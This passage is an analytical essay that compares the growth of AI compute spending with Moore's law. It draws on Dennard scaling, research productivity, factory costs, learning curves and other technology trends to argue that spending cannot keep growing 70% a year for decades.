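AI would also have to raise economic growth enormously. Once spending on compute reaches its maximum share of output, it can grow only as fast as output. Output would then have to grow 70% a year for purchases of compute to keep growing 2.3-fold a year, and triple each year for them to grow fourfold. If the share can rise from 1% to 10%, and the economy grows 3% a year in the meantime, this faster economic growth would have to begin within about four and a half years to sustain the 2.3-fold rate.

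A smaller acceleration in economic growth would help only a little. If AI immediately raised world economic growth to 20% a year, far faster than it has ever been, output would double in under four years. Spending that grew 70% a year would still reach 10% of output in six and a half years, two years later than with ordinary growth.

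## What had to grow to keep Moore's law going

The chip industry has sustained exponential growth for much longer than AI spending could keep growing at its present rate. The number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip has doubled about every two years for over half a century, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023). The trend could last this long partly because the inputs it needed grew much more slowly than the number of transistors, although they also grew exponentially.

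### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. His forecast was originally about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that adding components to a simple circuit makes each component cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. But a circuit with more components is more likely to contain a defect, and at some point the cost of discarded chips outweighs the savings. So at any given time, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip.

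Moore put this number at about 50 in 1965 and estimated that it had been doubling every year. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 in 1975. The Computer History Museum reports that he drew this trend line through just five data points, from 1959 to 1964. He also expected the cost per component to fall tenfold by 1970, or about 37% a year.

Ten years later the most complex chips were still close to this line. Moore, by then at Intel, which he had co-founded, looked at where the growth had come from. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the increase since 1959 into three sources:

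| Source | Increase, 1959–1975 | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 1.21 |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 1.24 |
| Better use of the chip's area | about 100-fold | 1.33 |
| All three | about 64,000-fold | 2.0 |

Moore thought chips would keep getting larger and lines finer for years. But designers had already filled most of the wasted space on a chip, and he expected at most another fourfold gain from filling the rest. Larger chips and finer lines alone give growth of about 1.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that by the end of the decade the pace might slow to a doubling every two years, which is the version of the law people use today.

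### Which trends have ended

People also use "Moore's law" to mean improvements in the cost, speed and energy use of computing. These used to accompany growth in transistor counts, but some have since slowed or stopped.

| Quantity | Earlier trend | More recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | doubled about every two years | about the same |
| Cost per transistor | fell for decades | stopped falling around 2011 |
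| Clock speed | rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000 | flat since about 2004 |
| Operations per joule | doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 | doubles every 2.7 years |

The often-quoted doubling time of 18 months came from Moore's colleague David House, who was talking about chip speed rather than the number of transistors.

International Business Strategies, a consultancy, estimates that the cost per transistor reached its lowest point with the 28-nanometer generation of chips and then rose to levels last seen around 2005, according to figures reported in the magazine Asterisk. If that is right, Moore's law in its original form, which was about the cheapest way to make a component, ended more than a decade ago. But these are one firm's estimates, and chipmakers keep their costs secret. AI chips have continued to deliver more computing per dollar, so if transistors did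 stop getting cheaper, designers must have been getting more computing out of each one.

### How smaller transistors saved power

For about thirty years, engineers could put more transistors on a chip without needing much more power for the same area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out the rules for this, now known as Dennard scaling. To shrink a transistor by a factor *k*, engineers divide its length, width and thickness by *k*, divide the voltages by *k*, and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by *k*. The electric fields inside the transistor stay the same, and the current falls by *k*. Since power is voltage times current,

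> power per transistor = (voltage ÷ *k*) × (current ÷ *k*) = original power ÷ *k*²

The transistor's area also falls by *k*², so the power per square millimeter doesn't change. With *k* = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, and draws the same power. It therefore does 2.8 times as much switching per watt. With a new generation every two years, energy efficiency would improve 1.7-fold a year, compared with 1.26- to 1.4-fold for AI chips today.

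Dennard and colleagues tested the rules on transistors built at two scales, one with an insulating layer five times thinner than the other. When they divided voltage and current by five, the measurements matched closely, except for leakage, the small current that flows even when a transistor is off. Leakage rises exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, and how steeply it rises depends on temperature rather than size. Engineers could in principle cool the chip in proportion to the shrinkage, but that would upset the other scaling relationships, and ordinary computers have to work at room temperature.

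Leakage was negligible in 1974 but had become a serious problem by 2005, when *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) reviewed three decades of scaling. The paper's figures imply that lowering the threshold voltage by 80 millivolts increases leakage about tenfold, so designers had to stop lowering it. They couldn't lower the supply voltage much either, because a transistor needs a supply voltage well above its threshold to switch quickly. Supply voltage has fallen slowly or not at all since the 130-nanometer generation of the early 2000s.

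If voltage stays constant while dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4, the energy per switch falls by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2.8. Twice as many transistors at the same clock speed then need 1.4 times as much power in the same area. Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

The industry hadn't followed Dennard's rules closely even before then. It kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through four generations, until the mid-1990s. It could do this because it had switched to CMOS circuits, which used about a tenth as much power as the previous type. Designers also doubled clock frequency with each generation, when scaling allowed only a 1.4-fold increase, and power per unit of area rose 30-fold over the period that Horowitz and colleagues studied. So Moore's law did require more power per chip, but power grew far less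 than the number of transistors.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without these savings, chips would eventually have melted. This is convincing for the decades when designers raised both clock speeds and transistor counts. But transistor counts kept doubling after Dennard scaling ended, because designers held clock speeds steady and let chips draw more power.

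### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending, since nobody has a list of them. According to their 2017 working paper of the same name, they collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used the share of patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of the budget went to semiconductor research. They then divided total spending by the average income of college-educated men in the US.

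The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. It treats spending on laboratories and materials as if it had gone to salaries, and it gives less weight to lower-paid researchers. In dollars, the increase was larger than 18-fold because salaries also rose.

They define research productivity as

> research productivity = growth rate of transistor density ÷ effective number of researchers

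"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the number of transistors on a chip as growing at a constant 35% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles it every two years. With growth constant, an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers means an 18-fold fall in research productivity, or growth per researcher. From 1971 to 2014, research effort rose by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every decade, while research productivity fell at nearly the same rate.

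The 18-fold figure depends on whose research counts:

| Research included | Increase, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold |
| Semiconductor research only, estimated from each firm's patents | 8-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer firms such as memory makers at half weight | 11-fold |
| All research by semiconductor firms, with conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 26-fold |
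| Intel only | 347-fold |

Intel's 347-fold increase is misleading because it mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up into a giant. In 1971 Intel was three years old and did only 0.4% of the industry's research. The other estimates of growth in research effort range from 4.8% to 7.6% a year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that these could be too high if the early records leave out more research than the later ones.

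According to the blog Nintil, this approach assumes steady progress and measures how much research it required. That assumption doesn't exaggerate the decline in productivity, because if Moore's law had slowed by 2014, productivity would have fallen even further. To allow for duplicated work, Bloom and colleagues also ran the calculation with an exponent of 0.75 on the number of researchers. With that adjustment, an 18-fold increase in researchers still counts as about a 9-fold increase in research effort.

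Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a more basic objection, that constant exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether ideas have become harder to find. Chips in 2014 had about 3 million times as many transistors as in 1971, so doubling the number meant adding vastly more transistors than it did in 1971. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Their measure is still the right one for the requirement claim, which is about what it takes to sustain exponential growth.

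At the research productivity of 2014, as many researchers as there were in 1971 would have taken 36 years to double transistor counts. This is not an estimate of how slow progress would have been if the industry had never expanded its research, because a smaller effort would have used up the easier ideas more slowly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the rapid growth in research may explain much of the fall in productivity. A slower Moore's law would therefore probably have needed less growth in research.

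### Factories and the firms that can afford them

Chipmakers also had to pay for increasingly expensive factories. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, is a rule of thumb that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, or grows 19% a year. At that rate, costs would rise about 1,700-fold over 43 years, from $5 million to more than $8 billion for a factory. Rock's law is much less precise than Moore's. It doesn't adjust for inflation, and factories have grown larger as well as more advanced.

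A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors. If it produces the same number of chips each year, the factory cost per chip rises by 19% a year while the number of transistors per chip rises by 41%, so the factory cost per transistor falls by about 16%.

The factory's owner still has to sell all those transistors. If their price halves every two years, customers have to buy more than twice as many over the same period for the industry's revenue to grow. For revenue to keep up with factory costs, which rise 19% a year, the number of transistors sold has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. New products created this demand, and revenue from each generation of chips helped pay for the next. In 1965 Moore expected cheap circuits to lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, all of which later became large markets for chips.

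When revenue grows more slowly than factory costs, fewer companies can afford to compete. If revenue grew by 10% a year and factory costs by 19%, the number of leading factories the industry could pay for would halve about every nine years. Around 2000, more than twenty companies made chips with the most advanced technology. By the late 2010s, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing to make the most advanced chips. Consolidation helped pay for Moore's law because each remaining company could spread its costs over more customers, but it can't continue once only one company is left.

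### How the industry kept to a schedule

A new generation of chips needs finer lithography, purer materials, and new software and test equipment, all at about the same time. These have to be used together, so a lithography machine that is ready two years before its light-sensitive coating earns little in the meantime. Suppliers also have to start development years before chipmakers place orders. A shared schedule reduces the risk that one late component will delay everyone else.

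Dennard's rules were an early version of such a schedule because they specified how far each dimension and voltage had to fall. Bohr (2007) writes in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that the rules "became a roadmap for the semiconductor industry". New generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and later every two years.

In the early 1990s the US semiconductor industry began publishing a formal roadmap, which became international by the end of the decade. It set out what each future generation of chips would need and when, and included problems nobody had solved yet. Equipment makers could use it to decide what to develop without knowing any customer's secret plans. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, still does this. Asterisk reports that the roadmap's chair, Paolo Gargini, predicted that photolithography,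 the technique that prints circuits with light, would reach its limits around 2029.

Suppliers can learn from a roadmap which machines chipmakers will need, but not how many chips customers will buy. A roadmap therefore can't remove the risk of overbuilding that makes today's suppliers of AI chips cautious.

Competition gave firms another reason to stick to the schedule. A company that skipped a generation would have to sell chips with half as many transistors as its rivals' for about the same price. A company that expected its rivals to deliver the next generation on time therefore had to plan for the same date, even if every company would have preferred to spend less.

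For this reason, many people describe Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Computer History Museum's *2015*, an article on the law's fiftieth anniversary, reports that Moore first meant his forecast to encourage customers to design computers around the newest chips. Intel's *Moore's Law* calls the law the principle that guided chip development from then on. Bloom and colleagues note that people often treat the doubling of transistor density as a target for research programs.

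There is good evidence that companies planned around the trend, but much weaker evidence that their expectations caused it. The museum and Intel were writing decades later, and Intel has an interest in presenting its founder's forecast as the industry's guiding principle. Progress stayed steady while research increased 18-fold, as we'd expect if firms raised their budgets as needed to meet a target. But firms with growing markets might have spent just as much on research without a target.

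Expectations also weren't enough to sustain several of the trends. Chipmakers had good reason to keep raising clock speeds after 2004, but heat prevented it. The annual doubling of the 1960s slowed for the technical reason Moore gave in 1975. So a shared target probably helped firms coordinate and invest, but only when progress was physically possible.

Many other technologies have also improved exponentially. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a generalized version of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially, on data for 53 technologies. The rate differed between technologies. Few of these industries had a forecast as famous as Moore's to aim for, so a self-fulfilling prophecy can't explain exponential improvement in general. A simpler explanation is that producers learn from experience and their experience grows exponentially.

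### Why growing output can make costs fall exponentially

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by the same percentage each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. This power law, known as Wright's law or a learning curve, appeared first in airplane production.

The economist Devendra Sahal later showed how it can produce a version of Moore's law. Suppose cumulative output *Q* grows exponentially at a continuous rate *g*, and cost *C* falls with cumulative output according to an exponent *w*:

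> *Q* = *Q*₀ × e^(*gt*)
>
> *C* = *B* × *Q*^(−*w*)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

> *C* = *B* × *Q*₀^(−*w*) × e^(−*wgt*)

*B* and *Q*₀ are constants, so cost falls exponentially over time at the rate *w* × *g*. In this model, cost falls steadily only because output grows steadily.

For example, if each doubling of cumulative output reduces cost by 20%, *w* is about 0.32. Cost then falls by 20% a year if cumulative output doubles every year, or by about 11% a year if it doubles every two years. For cost to halve every two years on the same learning curve, cumulative output would have to nearly triple every year.

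The two laws make different predictions if output stops growing. Suppose cumulative output has been doubling every two years, and annual output then stays at its latest level. Under Wright's law, each further doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the one before, so progress slows. If cost depends only on time, as in the generalized Moore's law, it keeps falling at the old rate. The table shows cost as a percentage of its starting level, again with a 20% reduction per doubling:

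| | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing, under either law | 33% | 11% |
| Output stops growing, cost depends on time | 33% | 11% |
| Output stops growing, cost depends on cumulative output | 64% | 54% |

### Why the record can't tell learning from time

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested which law predicts costs better. They collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminum and beer, with each series covering 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the early part of a series, predicted the later part and measured the error.

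Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well. Forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's result requires. When they calculated *w* directly from cost and production, it closely matched the predicted value, the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative production.

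This makes it hard to tell what causes progress. If the logarithm of cumulative output rises in a nearly straight line over time, output and time contain almost the same information, so either one can explain progress in a statistical model. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that includes both. It fitted past data well but predicted poorly, which they interpret as a sign that learning is hard to separate from other sources of progress.

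*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that even large swings in annual production have little effect on cumulative output. If cumulative output grows by 41% a year, the latest year's production makes up about 29% of the total. Halving that year's production would leave the total only about 15% below its trend. A short recession in an industry is therefore only a weak test of whether production drives progress.

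A long fall in production would be a better test, but Nagy and colleagues found few examples in their data, perhaps partly because people rarely keep ten years of records on a technology that no longer sells. They also tested Goddard's law, which links cost to annual output through economies of scale. It predicted costs less well than Wright's law over short periods, which suggests that cumulative experience matters. But its forecasts weren't much worse, so scale probably matters too.

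Lower costs could also raise output, since cheaper products attract more buyers. In the chip industry, causation probably ran both ways, with cheaper transistors opening new markets and revenue from those markets paying for research and factories that made transistors cheaper. Neither Wright's law nor the generalized Moore's law includes research spending, so a good fit to either can't show whether experience, scale or research lowered costs.

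For forecasts, the difference matters only if output growth changes. If cost depends on cumulative output, a forecaster who assumes that computing gets 30–40% cheaper each year is also implicitly assuming that chip production will keep growing exponentially.

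## Whether Moore's law is an exception

People who expect AI compute to keep growing often cite Moore's law as a precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on why it lasted, and there are two common explanations.

Moore's law can be read in two ways. On the first reading, it is a rare exponential that lasted because a large industry made everything chips depend on improve on the same schedule, so it is no guide to trends without such an industry. On the second, it fits the claim that exponential growth requires exponentially growing inputs. Research and capital had to grow exponentially too, but so much more slowly than transistor counts that they were easy to overlook. The standard presentation, as Slate Star Codex describes it, covers only the doubling of transistor counts.

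Both readings could be true. If the exception reading is right, we should ask whether AI has an industry that can do what the chip industry did, whereas if the slow-inputs reading is right, we should ask how fast AI's inputs have to grow.

### How rare Moore's law is

Exponential improvement is common, but it is usually slow. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimated how fast performance improves in 1,757 fields that together cover 97% of US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. More than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, and about 83% by less than 25%. Only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits, which they put at 36.5% a year, and more than half of those 201 are in computing and communications.

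These are rough estimates, because nobody has measured performance in most of the fields. Singh and colleagues started from 30 technologies with good measurements. They found that technologies whose patents were more central to the network of patent citations had improved faster, and used this relationship to estimate rates for the others. Some results are hard to believe, such as 229% a year for software that manages computer networks. But the estimates as a whole fit the direct measurements, which range from 3% to 65% a year for 28 technologies, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017).

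IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* finds that most gains outside electronics are between 1.5% and 3% a year. American corn yields have risen 2% a year since 1950, and the energy needed to make a ton of steel fell 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2010. The efficiency of steam turbines in power plants rose about 1.5% a year during the 20th century. AI depends on slowly improving technologies like these as well as on chips, since data centers need steel and electricity.

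Moore's law was unusually fast, which supports treating it as an exception. But that view also depends on a particular explanation for the speed, which we can test on other trends.

### Trends that lasted and trends that stopped

| Trend | Period | Annual change | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | +41% | about the same since |
| Price of solar modules | 1980–2013 | −10% | still falling in 2013 |
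| Cost of DNA sequencing | 13 years of data | −57% | fell very unevenly |
| Processor clock speed | 1981–2000 | +37% | flat since about 2004 |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | +5.6% | flat since |
| New drugs per research dollar | 1950–2010 | −7.4% | decline may have ended |

Solar power improved for decades even though it began without an industry as large as the chip industry behind it. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend over the past 150 years, and nuclear electricity has become two to three times more expensive since its early years. For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three, so a shared expectation of cheap nuclear power was not enough to produce it.

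The cost of DNA sequencing fell 57% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, compared with 39% for transistors. According to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, the first human genome took more than ten years and $3 billion to sequence, and later ones took a few days and about $1,000. This comparison exaggerates the gain somewhat, because the first project also had to develop the methods. The typical variation from year to year was as large as the average yearly fall, so progress came in jumps, as we'd expect when laboratories switch to a new method. Rapid improvement evidently doesn't require a roadmap and half a century of coordinated investment.

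An industry's roadmap and customers are not enough to guarantee continued exponential growth. Clock speeds rose 37% a year in the same industry as transistor counts, with the same roadmap and customers. In 2000, someone comparing the two trends would have seen almost twenty years of similar growth in each and no sign of which would end first. Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk by a programmer, recalls that Intel abandoned a 7-gigahertz chip because it gave off 150 watts of heat.

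Airliners stopped getting faster for a different reason. They flew at 170 kilometers per hour in the 1920s, 333 in the 1930s, 480 in the 1940s and nearly 1,000 in the 1950s, when Boeing introduced the 707. Boeing then put its best engineers on a plane that would fly at about 2,900 kilometers per hour, and designed the 747 as a stopgap until it was ready. Engineers knew how to build fast planes, and the supersonic Concorde carried passengers for about 25 years. But higher speeds took more fuel and exotic materials, people on the ground objected to sonic booms, and few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. Today's Boeing 787 flies at about the same speed as the 707. (IEEE Spectrum has it a few percent faster, Idle Words slower.)

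Drug research is a better example of complements, where a shortage of one input limits the value of the others, than of a trend that stopped. The number of drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, according to *When Quality Beats Quantity*. Researchers call this hundredfold fall "Eroom's law", after "Moore" spelled backwards. Several research tools, including DNA sequencing, became orders of magnitude cheaper over the same years, according to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, but *When Quality Beats Quantity* suggests that researchers had run short of laboratory models that reliably predict how a drug will work in patients.

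Eroom's law may have ended. Drug approvals rose from an average of 25 a year in 2000–2010 to about 50 in 2018–2024, and there were 46 in 2025, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. If approvals per dollar had kept halving every nine years, research spending would have risen nearly sevenfold between those two periods, which seems unlikely.

These cases don't support the idea that Moore's law lasted simply because a large industry was determined to keep it going. Industry and coordination helped, but a trend could still end because of physical limits, as with clock speed, or because customers already had as much as they wanted, as with airliners.

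### Whether exponential improvement always needs exponential effort

The comparison cases fit the slow-inputs reading better, though not perfectly. Solar modules got about 10% cheaper a year while installed solar capacity grew much faster, at up to 1.5-fold a year between 2001 and 2010, according to Epoch AI. If costs fall with cumulative output, as learning curves assume, the steady price decline depended on that growth.

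But Singh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Magee in which performance kept improving exponentially even in technologies where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. They take this as a sign that long-run improvement doesn't depend on effort. They also found little relation between the number of patents in a field and its rate of improvement.

This is a good reason not to treat the slow-inputs reading as a law for every technology. It is weaker evidence about chips, because patents are only a rough measure of research, and a firm can spend more on each one. Bloom and colleagues measured spending directly and found that research on chips had grown 18-fold.

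The finding also concerns the performance of a product, such as the number of transistors on one chip, while AI compute is a total across many chips. A laboratory could in principle find better designs every year with a constant staff, but running ten times as many chips of the same kind takes ten times as much electricity. Moore's law corresponds to the improvement in each AI chip, which is only one of the factors multiplied to give total compute.

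AI compute is therefore more comparable to other fast-growing totals than to transistor counts. Epoch AI found that AI training compute was growing faster than the peak growth rates of mobile phone adoption (twofold a year from 1980 to 1987), solar installation and human genome sequencing (3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015). Those peaks lasted seven to nine years, but Epoch AI chose the periods because growth was fastest then, so we can't infer from them how long such growth normally lasts.

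### Why lasting trends are easier to remember

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the examples aren't a fair sample. Suppose 1,000 technologies start to improve exponentially, and each trend has a 5% chance of ending each year. After 50 years, about 77 trends are left. Someone who studies only those 77 will find 50 years of steady progress in every case and might conclude that such trends rarely end.

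Not Boring's *I, Exponential*, a newsletter essay about what keeps exponential progress going, uses three examples: Moore's law, Swanson's law for solar modules and the "Genome Law" for sequencing. Trends that last tend to get names, so comparing these three with similar efforts that failed could teach us more about what kept them going.

The selection began with Moore himself. According to The Technium, a blog about technology, he tracked many quantities, including cost per transistor, number of pins and circuit speed. His law came from the number of components per chip, which formed a neat curve.

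More systematic studies have a milder form of the same problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve. They also kept trends that changed course, and found that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But they used each technology's full record to decide whether to keep it, and a forecaster at the start of the period couldn't have known which 13 to leave out.

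People also remember some failures, such as Eroom's law and the stalled speed of airliners, a favorite example among skeptics. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2011), a blog post on the future of computing, uses airliner speed to argue that once a trend meets its limit, innovation moves on to other measures of progress. Trends that ended quietly are the most likely to be missing from the discussion. The tenfold annual growth in AI compute that ended around 2018 is one example, because most forecasters now extrapolate the slower trend that followed.

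Because of the selection effect, we can't use a list of famous exponentials to estimate how likely any given exponential is to last, so we have to look at what each one needs to continue. The selection effect doesn't make growth in AI compute any more likely to stop next year.

### Eight times as fast

The table compares Moore's law with AI compute. Growth is given as an annual growth factor.

| | Moore's law | AI compute |
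|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.41 (transistors per chip) | 5 (largest training runs); 2.5 (capacity sold worldwide) |
| Research | 1.07 | about 3 |
| Capital | 1.19 (cost of a leading factory) | 1.7 (spending by the largest cloud companies) |
| Size | leading factory: under 0.01% of world output | four largest cloud companies: about 0.7% of world output a year |
| Coordination | public roadmap for the whole industry | contracts and buyers' own forecasts |
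| Demand | many products and customers | a few large buyers, whose spending is overtaking their cash flow |

The most important difference between Moore's law and AI is how fast the inputs grow. Chip research grew 7% a year, doubling about every ten years. AI spending grows 70% a year, doubling about every 16 months, so it goes through the same number of doublings roughly eight times as fast.

Chip research took 43 years to grow 18-fold, whereas spending that grows 70% a year does so in less than five and a half years. On current plans, the largest cloud companies' capital spending will double about one and a half times between 2024 and 2026, an increase that took chip research nearly 16 years.

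Comparing research with capital spending isn't quite fair. The cost of a leading chip factory doubled about every four years, and AI capital spending doubles three times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's research inputs have been tripling every year, which means they double about 16 times as fast as the chip industry's research inputs did. The figure of eight, from comparing research with capital spending, falls between these two. By all three comparisons, AI's inputs double several times faster than the chip industry's did.

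The growth rate of inputs matters more because AI spending is already large. TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 0.05% of world output, and the four largest cloud companies plan to spend 13 times as much. An input that starts at 1% of today's world output takes 34 years to reach 10% if it grows 7% a year, and a little over four years if it grows 70% a year.

Each doubling of AI spending buys about 1.6 doublings of computing capacity, which is a respectable return. In the chip industry, each doubling of factory costs came with two doublings of transistors per chip, and each doubling of research effort came with about five. But the industry's main advantage over AI was that transistor counts needed to double only once every two years.

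The chip industry also had a shared roadmap and many kinds of customers, while AI's suppliers depend on a few large buyers. If those buyers decide that their models are good enough, as airlines decided that their planes were fast enough, demand could weaken long before engineers reach a physical limit.

### What AI has in its favor

AI has much of what kept Moore's law going. A large and profitable industry is paying for it, with far more money than chipmakers ever had. Revenue is growing quickly, at least at the leading developers. Many investors and suppliers plan around continued growth, much as chip companies planned around Moore's law. Developers that fall behind lose out to competitors.

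Industries are also good at working around inputs that improve slowly. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, noted that the speed of arithmetic had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years and the bandwidth of ordinary memory only 30-fold. If memory remained the bottleneck and developers wouldn't spend more than twice as long moving data, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030. The article also listed several ways around this limit, and training compute had grown far more than threefold by 2025. Buying more chips helps because each comes with its own memory.

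AI might also take over part of the research that improves it, which no earlier product could do. Axios reports that this is why optimists think AI will escape the limits that other technologies met. The argument is serious because the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose mainly as ideas became harder to find.

If spending on AI compute stopped growing, chip price-performance would have to improve about 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.35-fold to sustain the present growth in the amount of compute purchased. That is nearly three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If chip research works as Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest, it would require about three times as much research immediately. Each doubling of transistor counts also raised the research needed for the next one by about 14%, so at this faster pace research would have to keep growing by nearly 20% a year. AI systems that could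 do the work of chip researchers might well supply that much research.

Automated researchers would still need factories to make the new chips. In the two to three years it takes to build a factory, the best design would improve six- to fourteenfold. Each factory would have to switch to new designs almost continuously, and many improvements need new equipment, not just a new layout. Automated research could therefore reduce AI's dependence on ever larger budgets only if it sped up manufacturing as well as design. So far, AI doesn't seem to be speeding up even its own software research without more compute and people.

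### The pace that Moore's law supports

If AI compute grew by 41% a year, as transistor counts did, price-performance gains of 30–40% a year would provide nearly all of the growth. Spending would have to grow by only 1–9% a year, close to the rate many industries sustain for decades. Chip sales have instead grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which requires spending to rise by about 80–90% a year.

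Moore's law is therefore a good reason to expect that AI compute could keep growing by tens of percent a year for a long time, provided chip research and production also keep growing. It doesn't support forecasts in which spending grows by 70% or more every year for decades, because nothing the chip industry depended on grew nearly that fast for that long.
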